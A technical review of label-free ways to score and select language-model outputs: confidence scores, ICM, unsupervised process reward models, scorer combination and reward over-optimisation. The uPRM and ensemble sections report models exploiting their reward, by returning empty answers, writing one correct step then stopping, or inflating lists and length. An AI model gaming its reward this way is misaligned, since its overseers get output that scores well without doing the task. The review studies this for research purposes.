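An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a web shop. Its confidence in a step is a poor indicator of whether the step helps. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled eight complete attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks covering tool use, online shopping and customer service. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, of the attempts selected using each score.

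| Method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Self-certainty | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| DeepConf, tail confidence | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepConf, least confident parts | 27.4 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| At least one success in eight | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Self-certainty did worse than a random choice on all four benchmarks with both models. A plausible explanation is that confidence is higher for fluent, predictable text, even when that text makes no progress on the task. An attempt full of polite, standard phrases can then outscore one that makes the right database query. In one example from Oh and colleagues that fits this explanation, a customer-service agent correctly refused to cancel a flight. The model's log-probabilities were low for the tool calls it needed to reach that decision, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences.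 They did not test the explanation separately.

Their alternative, the *progress advantage*, compares two versions of the same model. For each token, it is

log [p(token | trained model) / p(token | reference model)],

where the trained model has gone through reinforcement learning and the reference is an earlier version. If a tool call has a probability of 0.6 in the trained model and 0.2 in the reference, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. A stock phrase with a probability of 0.9 in both scores zero, so fluency that was there before the training cancels out.

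Oh and colleagues prove that this ratio is proportional to the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. The proof assumes that training found the best possible model under its reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference. Real training only approximates this, and developers often do not publish the right reference model. In a puzzle game where Oh and colleagues had trained the model themselves, scoring with the true reference picked a successful attempt whenever one existed, while scoring with a substitute was only a little better than random choice.

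The progress advantage needs no labels for the task at hand, but it reuses whatever rewards the developers trained the model on, which may include human judgements. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which requires known outcomes. They report that one fixed rule still beat the other methods.

High confidence can even predict success on one set of tasks and failure on a similar set. Oh and colleagues used self-certainty to predict which of Gemma4-4B's attempts had succeeded on two sets of customer-service tasks. The AUROC was 0.840 for 50 airline tasks and 0.397 for 114 retail tasks. A developer who had validated the score on the airline tasks would therefore have selected worse attempts on the retail tasks.

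### Limits of answer keys

Most answer keys cover only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct. Kang and colleagues say self-certainty suits open-ended tasks, but their evidence comes from programming problems, where running tests shows whether a program works. Those results tell us little about whether people would prefer the letters or essays that the score selects, especially if the score favours familiar phrasing.

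The models in these experiments are also well behind the current frontier. Most have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, dates from 2025. Stronger models may judge their own answers better, but their remaining mistakes may also be harder to detect. Outside researchers often cannot run the same tests on stronger models, because self-certainty requires the full next-token distribution, which companies generally do not provide for closed models. Older contests would also be of little use for testing such models, since GPT-OSS-120B already reached 97% on AIME 2025 by majority vote, which leaves less than one problem for a better selector to gain.

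## Benchmarks with known answers: scorers trained or combined without labels

Self-certainty is a formula that anyone with a model's token probabilities can apply. Developers can also train a scorer, but this usually takes thousands of answers that people have marked as right or wrong. Some researchers instead train on marks that a model produced. Others use how often existing scorers agree with each other to decide which ones to trust. Both approaches have come close to the results obtained with human labels on standard benchmarks, although they sometimes still use human labels elsewhere in the method.

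### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole set of claims at once. A claim might be "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and its label is True or False. ICM searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It tries to maximise

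U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and their labels) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight that starts at 50. To calculate each term of the sum, software puts the other labelled claims into the prompt as examples and reads off the probability that the model gives to the label yᵢ.

Under the rules about contradictions, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct, and A and B cannot each be better than the other. Without such rules, the search could label every claim True, because each label would then be very easy to predict from the rest.

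Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

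| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | U at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The first row beats the second because the model's idea of harmlessness favours honesty, and it beats the third because its labels follow a single idea throughout. But the last row has the highest score of all, since a penalty of 4 is small next to the other term. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising U left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions directly:

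1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim, and give it the label that the model considers more probable in view of the current labels.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims involved, and choose the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
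5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Step 2 can also return to claims that already have labels, so the search can correct early mistakes. In one test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

### Labelling, selection and training in the ICM results

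Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,600 claims per task and measured how often the models labelled new claims correctly. The table compares ICM's labels with two alternatives. Alpaca is a set of paired responses to user requests.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
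| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On Alpaca, ICM's labels did better than human labels, but each human label in the training set came from a single annotator. The correct answers in the test set were the majority opinion of four people. This shows that ICM can beat one noisy annotator at predicting what several people prefer.

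These figures measure labelling accuracy, which can be high even when selection is poor. Suppose a scorer accepts 77% of right solutions and 23% of wrong ones. If half of the candidates are right, 77% of those it accepts are right. On a harder problem, where a fifth of the candidates are right, only 46% of those it accepts are right.

The kind of mistake in the labels matters too. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels still gave better results in many-example prompts. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, that would help the model learn from the labels, but the resulting scorer would also make the model's usual mistakes.

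The result closest to best-of-n selection comes from a reward model trained on labels from a faster variant of ICM. The team used this variant with a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. The resulting reward model picked the better response in 79% of pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. It beat a reward model trained on 512 human labels, but one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. Picking the better of two responses is like best-of-n with two candidates, although these pairs came from the benchmark and not from one base model.

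The team then used the reward models to train two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants. The assistant trained with ICM's labels matched the one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These results come from training rather than best-of-n selection. Wen and colleagues did not report what people thought of the two assistants or test the ICM scorer on larger pools of candidates.

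### Simpler methods, and labels in the consistency rule

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM produce its gains. Two examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. This is probably because even wrongly labelled examples show the model the format and topic of the task. Much of ICM's improvement over an unaided model may therefore not require search.

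Two other parts, bootstrapping and consistency between labels, explained most of the rest. In bootstrapping, the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next. Together, the two parts closed 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap with fine-tuning.

For GSM8K, the consistency step is a form of best-of-n. For each question, software finds the solution with the highest score and marks it True, along with any others that reach the same numerical answer. It marks the rest False. If no solution scores above zero, it marks them all False. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on labels made this way from the model's unaided judgements almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

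The label-free methods no longer nearly matched correct labels when the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. Correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%, close to chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a small training set brings out what a model can already do, while a large one also teaches it something new. They did not test ICM itself at this size.

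They also found that the TruthfulQA experiment uses the answer key. Its consistency rule gives two answers to a question the same label if and only if their true labels match. For example, the question about the largest European city that does not host its national government has London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers, and the rule forces all four to have the same label. A model that labels London wrong will therefore label Saint Petersburg wrong too, even if it has no information about Saint Petersburg. The 90.9% for TruthfulQA is therefore not a label-free result, and nobody has measured how much of it depends on the rule.

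Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires labels. ICM was slow because every step rechecks all the labels so far. Labelling 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

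### When something else is more prominent than truth

ICM finds a concept the model already has, so it fails if nothing points the model to the intended one. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. No method could have inferred such an arbitrary preference, but real users also have preferences that a prompt does not fully describe.

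A more worrying case is a model that has the intended concept but also a more prominent one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this case with bootstrapping and with several *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and gives similarly accurate labels.

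In one experiment, the methods had to tell a right GSM8K solution from a wrong one. The researchers altered one of the two, chosen at random, so the change gave no information about which was right. When the prompt had a character agree with one solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2, probably because agreement is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

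Stating the goal in the prompt did not solve the problem. On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On a set of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness when the prompt asked about explicitness, with bootstrapping an exception. Political leaning and toxicity are real patterns in the training text, so even if pretraining rules out most consistent falsehoods, as Qiu and colleagues argue, it gives little protection here.

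The same thing could happen in best-of-n. Candidates for one prompt differ in correctness, but also in tone, length and how much they agree with the user. If agreement with the user is the most prominent difference, a label-free scorer may learn to reward agreement instead of correctness.

Canavan and colleagues also tested training sets made up almost entirely of one kind of example. In a test on detecting malicious computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were safe, and no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. More surprisingly, in mathematics, two kinds of probe did worse when every training solution was correct, but as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong.

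A third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. Some methods separated right from wrong mathematics answers with an AUROC above 0.8, but gave the opinions about equally confident scores. Best-of-n with such a scorer would return a high-scoring answer to a question that has no correct one, and the user could not tell this from the score. Combining several probes, or adding labelled data from an easier task, helped in some of these tests but not reliably.

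### Scoring the first wrong step

A process reward model usually learns from experts who have marked each step of many solutions. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train one without marks on the steps or the final answers, and call it uPRM. They start with an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as a judge. After each step of a solution, the judge gives a probability p⁺ that the step is correct and p⁻ that it is wrong, and the two add up to 1. The score for the claim that step j contains the first mistake is

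S(j) = log p⁺₁ + log p⁺₂ + … + log p⁺ⱼ₋₁ + log p⁻ⱼ.

For the claim that there is no mistake, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all the steps. Here is an example for a three-step solution whose steps have p⁺ values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3:

| First mistake | Calculation | Probability | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 | −1.71 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 | −0.69 |
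| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 | −1.53 |

The judge's best guess is therefore that step 3 is the first wrong one.

Judging solutions one at a time is not very reliable, so the training procedure scores about 13 together. It puts them into one long prompt, each with a proposed position for its first mistake. The judge scores each position after reading the earlier solutions and their proposed positions, and the joint score is the average of these scores. Like ICM, this favours positions that follow a pattern the judge can recognise.

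It also creates a shortcut. If every earlier solution carries the same mark, the judge tends to predict that mark for the next solution, whatever the solution contains. Gadetsky and colleagues saw high scores for proposals that marked the first step of every solution as wrong, and for proposals that found no mistakes at all. They added a penalty that applies only when these two kinds of mark together make up more than 75% of a batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more. In a batch of 13 solutions of equal length, the penalty starts at ten such marks.

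This correction makes a weak assumption about the data. If 90% of the solutions in a batch had no mistakes, the penalty would count against the true marks. Gadetsky and colleagues found little difference when they varied the threshold, but they used the same training data throughout.

The final scorer is a copy of the judge with a small number of extra trainable weights. For each solution, it gives a probability to every possible position of the first mistake. Training draws proposals from these probabilities and adjusts the weights to maximise

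average joint score + γ · average entropy of the scorer's probabilities.

The entropy term rewards uncertainty, which stops the scorer from settling too early on one pattern. At γ = 1, the scorer became almost certain of every mark within 400 updates, and at γ = 9 it stayed close to a uniform guess, so the team used γ = 3. They could see both problems in the training curves without using labels. After training, uPRM scores each solution separately.

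ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions with known first mistakes, measures how well this works. On its olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, uPRM found the first mistake in 34% of the flawed solutions, compared with 19% for the untrained judge. It correctly passed 48% of the flawless ones, compared with 44% for the judge. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the improvement, but the judge had no training on these scores, so the experiment does not show how much training on separate scores would have achieved.

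### Best-of-8, tree search and training with uPRM

Even a scorer that misses most first mistakes may pick good answers, because selection only requires better solutions to score higher. Gadetsky and colleagues tested this on three mathematics benchmarks. They sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and ranked them by the score of the last step. Average accuracy was 60.1% with uPRM and 60.0% to 60.8% with eight published scorers trained on human marks or known answers. A supervised scorer trained on the same solutions as uPRM, but with the human marks, reached 60.0%. At least one of the eight sampled answers was right on 69.1% of the problems.

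The differences between the scorers are small compared with the variation between runs, so uPRM selected about as well as the supervised scorers. But the comparison doesn't include a random choice or a majority vote over the same answers, so all ten scorers may have had similar results because they improved only slightly on a random choice. All of them fell more than eight points short of the ceiling.

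The paper's headline gain, 6.9 percentage points over a majority vote, comes from tree search rather than best-of-n. In tree search, uPRM scores partial solutions and the model continues the most promising ones, so the scorer influences what the model writes as well as which answer the user gets. The gain was measured with a budget of 256 answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Tree search beat best-of-n by 2.8 points, so best-of-n beat the majority vote by about 4 points. For larger models, the advantage over a majority vote shrank and tree search became less accurate.

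Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as the reward in reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on the same three benchmarks. "Known answers" means the model got a reward when its final answer was correct.

| Model in training | Known answers | Supervised scorer | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
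| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |

*These figures use the last saved version before the model started to exploit the scorer in at least one run.

The absolute gains warrant some caution because every model in the table is from the Qwen family. Wen and colleagues point to evidence that even random rewards can raise Qwen models' benchmark scores, probably because the models saw some of the problems in pretraining. This problem matters less when comparing reward sources.

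The models learned to exploit the supervised scorer by returning empty or nearly empty responses, which scored about 0.65. This took fewer than 50 training iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither Qwen2.5-Math model showed any sign of exploiting uPRM by the end of training.

Qwen2.5-7B did exploit uPRM after about 100 iterations, in a less obvious way. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the unknown constant in the equation of a parabola, it wrote only that it would use the two given points, and got a score of 0.98. The score doesn't require a final answer, so a correct step can score highly without answering the question. In best-of-n, a developer could prevent this by discarding candidates without a final answer, but there is no such simple check for an essay.

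To find out why uPRM was harder to exploit, the researchers trained another scorer by the ordinary supervised method, but on marks that uPRM had produced. A model trained with this scorer learned to write a complete solution as a single long step, rather than to give empty responses. The type of exploitation therefore seems to depend more on the marks than on the training method. It is still unclear why uPRM's marks give this protection, and the experiment covered only Qwen2.5-7B.

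### Estimating how good each scorer is

Developers with several scorers can combine them, but a plain average gives a poor scorer as much influence as a good one, and telling them apart normally takes labels. Statisticians have long known a way to do this without labels. If scorers make their mistakes independently, the ones that agree most with the others are probably the most accurate.

Suppose each scorer votes +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Let π be a scorer's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, and let b be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. If the scorers are independent once we know whether an answer is right, the covariance between the votes of scorers i and j is

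(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

Suppose three scorers have balanced accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and half of the answers in the pool are right. The covariances between their votes are 0.48 for the first and second scorers, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.12 for the second and third. Someone who saw only the votes could recover the accuracies from these covariances. For the first scorer, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, and the square root, 0.8, corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 90%. The votes would look the same if all three scorers were wrong just as often as they are now right, so the method has to assume that most scorers do better than chance.

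Shared mistakes can make this calculation badly wrong. Suppose the second and third scorers both give higher scores to long answers, which raises their covariance from 0.12 to 0.32. The estimated accuracies then become 74%, 99% and 66%, so the best scorer looks mediocre and the second looks almost perfect.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use this idea in a system called Weaver. It discards unreliable scorers, turns the other scores into yes-or-no votes, estimates how accurate each scorer is, and returns the answer most likely to be right given the votes. It needs labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate the share of right answers. One variant also groups questions by how many of their answers are right, which takes more labels.

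Weaver reached an average of 87.7% on four benchmarks, using up to 33 scorers to choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. A majority vote reached 72.2%, and at least one answer was right on 91.9% of the questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues stress that Weaver's average slightly exceeds the 86.7% of OpenAI's o3-mini, but that lead depends on Weaver's score of 72.1% on difficult science questions. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, ran Weaver's published code on what appears to be the same data and got 66.4%, which would lower the average to 86.2%, just below o3-mini.

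Running so many scorers takes a lot of computation, so the Weaver paper also trains a scorer with 400 million parameters to reproduce their combined votes. This scorer kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by 99.97%. Training used 80% of each benchmark's questions and testing used the other 20%, so the result doesn't show how well the scorer would do on a new kind of task.

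### Combining scorers with no labels at all

Lee and colleagues' method, FUSE, does without even Weaver's small labelled set. It also relies less on independence. Weaver treats all the scorers as independent of one another once we know whether an answer is right. FUSE requires this only within each group of three, and adjusts the votes to make it more nearly true:

1. Choose a cut-off for each scorer that turns its scores into yes-or-no votes.
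2. Measure how far the votes depart from independence, and change the cut-offs to reduce this.
3. Estimate each scorer's accuracy from the covariances, and discard scorers that seem worse than chance.
4. For every group of three scorers, calculate the probability that each answer is right. Average these probabilities over all the groups.
5. Use the averages as pseudo-labels to fit a weighted combination of the original scores, and return the answer that it ranks highest.

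Step 2 needs no labels because the votes alone can reveal dependence between scorers. If scorers i, j and k are independent, the three-way covariance of their votes divided by the two-way covariance of i and j depends only on k. If this ratio changes when other scorers replace i and j, the scorers are not independent.

However, passing this check does not show that the votes measure correctness. If every scorer responds to length, and their mistakes about length are independent, all the equations still hold with "long" in place of "right". FUSE would then estimate how well each scorer detects long answers and return an answer that they rate as long. Canavan and colleagues found the same problem in single scorers, and adding more scorers does not remove it if they all share the same preference.

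The table gives average accuracy on five sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with 100 answers per question. Lee and colleagues supplied Weaver with labels for 5% of the questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.4% | 63.1% |
| Majority vote | 52.3% | 67.6% |
| Plain average of the scorers | 60.1% | 77.9% |
| Weaver | 64.3% | 81.8% |
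| FUSE | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| At least one right answer | 96.9% | 88.6% |

FUSE matched Weaver without the labels Weaver uses. A plain average of the scorers already provided most of the gain over a majority vote, and estimating the scorers' accuracy added about four points. Combining the scorers this way requires no labels, but many of them are reward models that developers trained on human preferences.

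The advantage was small on harder questions. Lee and colleagues took 649 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam and drew 50 answers to each from Gemini 3 Pro. They kept only questions with at least one right answer, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. A random choice was right 52.1% of the time and FUSE 54.3%, a difference of about 14 questions. Weaver and the plain average both did slightly worse than a random choice.

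On 123 problems based on proposals for the International Mathematical Olympiad, FUSE and the plain average both reached 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for a majority vote. The nine scorers in that test were about equally good and made nearly independent mistakes, so weighting them differently could help little.

### Scorers that read hidden states

As a language model writes, it computes lists of numbers called *hidden states*, which can contain information about whether an answer is right. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a scorer called SWIFT. For each token, SWIFT calculates a reward r and a weight g between 0 and 1 from the hidden states of all the model's layers. The answer's score is the weighted average of the rewards, Σ g·r / Σ g. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SWIFT has about 270,000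 parameters, while ordinary reward models have billions.

SWIFT needs labels for training. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 problems from each dataset, with eight solutions to each problem, each labelled by whether it reached the reference answer. On competition mathematics, averaged over three models and three pool sizes, it selected the right answer 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best of the larger reward models. Training on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test helps SWIFT in this comparison, but a large reward model that the team fine-tuned on the same datasets reached only 51.1%.

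Contrast-consistent search is the best-known way to read hidden states without correctness labels, though Farquhar and colleagues criticised it for picking up features other than truth. When Wen and colleagues tested it, it scored 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, well below ICM on each. Even these figures depend on labels. The method does not determine which of its two outputs means "true" or which layer of the model to read, and Wen and colleagues reported the most accurate combination for each task, which a user without labels could not have identified.

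## Experiments with a simulated true preference: measuring and limiting over-optimisation

People cannot judge thousands of candidates for every prompt, so researchers who study open-ended writing at large n use a strong reward model in their place. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It has four steps:

1. Take a large reward model, the *gold* model, and treat its score as target quality.
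2. Sample pairs of outputs from a base model, and label the output with the higher gold score as the better one.
3. Train a smaller reward model on these labels. Its score is the proxy score.
4. Select outputs by the proxy score, and grade them by the gold score.

Researchers can use one pool of N outputs, sorted by proxy score, to compute the average gold score of the selected output for every n up to N. The output ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n, so the average weights its gold score by that fraction.

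### The fitted curve

The gold model in the original experiments had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, and the curve fitted this formula:

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues calculated that divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. A gold score of zero is the base model's average. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it falls. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 2 nats, or about 19 candidates, the score returns to zero at 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates.

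The team chose this formula after trying several on data for up to 1,000 candidates. It then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. A larger base model gained less from selection because its outputs were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as with a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused it.

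### How much training data the scorer needs

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing, while training once on four times as many helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

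Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for a scaling law using newer models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the gain in gold score at the best n.

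This peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit from a simplified theory, in which the qualities of different outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a new prompt, and K is the KL divergence, no method can gain more than

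σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and, in this theory, provide no information about any others. A method can therefore do no better than return the best of the roughly 2pM relevant outputs among those compared. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

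With no comparisons, the limit is zero. But the theory leaves out the information about quality that a pretrained model already has, so we can't use it to determine how far label-free selection can go.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used each proxy as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training reached the same gold score, and began to over-optimise, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. Best-of-n only re-weights outputs that the base model already produces, and its divergence grows with log n. Each training step starts from the model produced by the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

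The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score for a given proxy score, but later reached a higher peak. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

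### Combining several scorers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether combining several proxies reduces over-optimisation compared with using one. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. They trained five proxies on the same data, each with a different random seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

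They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The table shows how these rules can lead to different choices between two candidates.

| Candidate | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

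The average selects A because of a single very high score, which may be a mistake. The other two rules select B.

With up to 12,500 candidates, neither of these two cautious rules over-optimised, even with noisy labels, whereas averaging did when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, the ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than a single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. A single proxy may be well past its peak there, so the advantage over a single proxy at its best n would be smaller. Four proxies did nearly as well as five.

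### Errors that all the scorers share

An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to measure this disagreement. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times to produce 25 reward models. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, their choices differed more than half the time.

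Reward models that shared their pretraining were more alike than those pretrained separately, so they made weaker ensembles. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries against the base model's ordinary ones. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when it was selected using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% using one with separate pretraining.

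Eisenstein and colleagues found errors common to every ensemble member by training models against the ensembles, which optimises the score harder than best-of-n does. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the human data for a chat assistant, but about 50% of the model's responses after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was quality. When the reward was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

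Shared errors are a serious problem for label-free ensembles. Several confidence scores from one model all depend on the same pretraining, so they are likely to share more errors than five separately trained reward models do.

### When there is a single turning point

Khalaf and colleagues analyse the turning point mathematically. They define it for any selection method with an adjustable setting, such as n in best-of-n. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's outputs and write r(u) for the quality of outputs at that percentile.

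Their theorem is that average quality either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. For example, if r(u) = 1.0823u − 1.9221u² + u³, average quality rises from 0.150 with one candidate to 0.160 with two, falls to 0.151 with ten, and climbs back towards 0.160. The theorem holds if r(u) itself changes direction at most once.

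With a very large pool, the selected output will score near the top of the range. If quality falls as the score approaches its maximum, adding candidates will eventually make the output worse, however well the score tracks quality at lower values.

### Finding the best n

Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the turning point, HedgeTune, solves the equation

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

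The factor after r(u) is the rate at which the probability of returning an output at percentile u changes as n grows. It is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above. Increasing n therefore moves probability from lower-scoring outputs to higher-scoring ones, and the solution to the equation is the n at which this stops helping.

If r(u) = u − ½u²⁰, quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 89th percentile, where it is 0.84, and then drops to 0.5 at the top.

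| Candidates | Winner's average percentile | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 89 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 98 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.51 |

The solution of the equation is about 7.8, so the best choice is eight candidates.

HedgeTune can use any score that gives each output a fixed number, including a label-free one, but it needs true scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from an AI judge or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. If the best n is large, the sample must be large too. At n = 100, the equation weighs outputs above the 99th percentile against those below it, and a random sample of 500 outputs contains only about five above that percentile.

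### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Another option is to keep n fixed and use soft best-of-n, the less strict version that Aminian and colleagues also studied. It picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). If three candidates score 0, 0.5 and 1, their chances of being picked at λ = 2 are about 9%, 24% and 67%.

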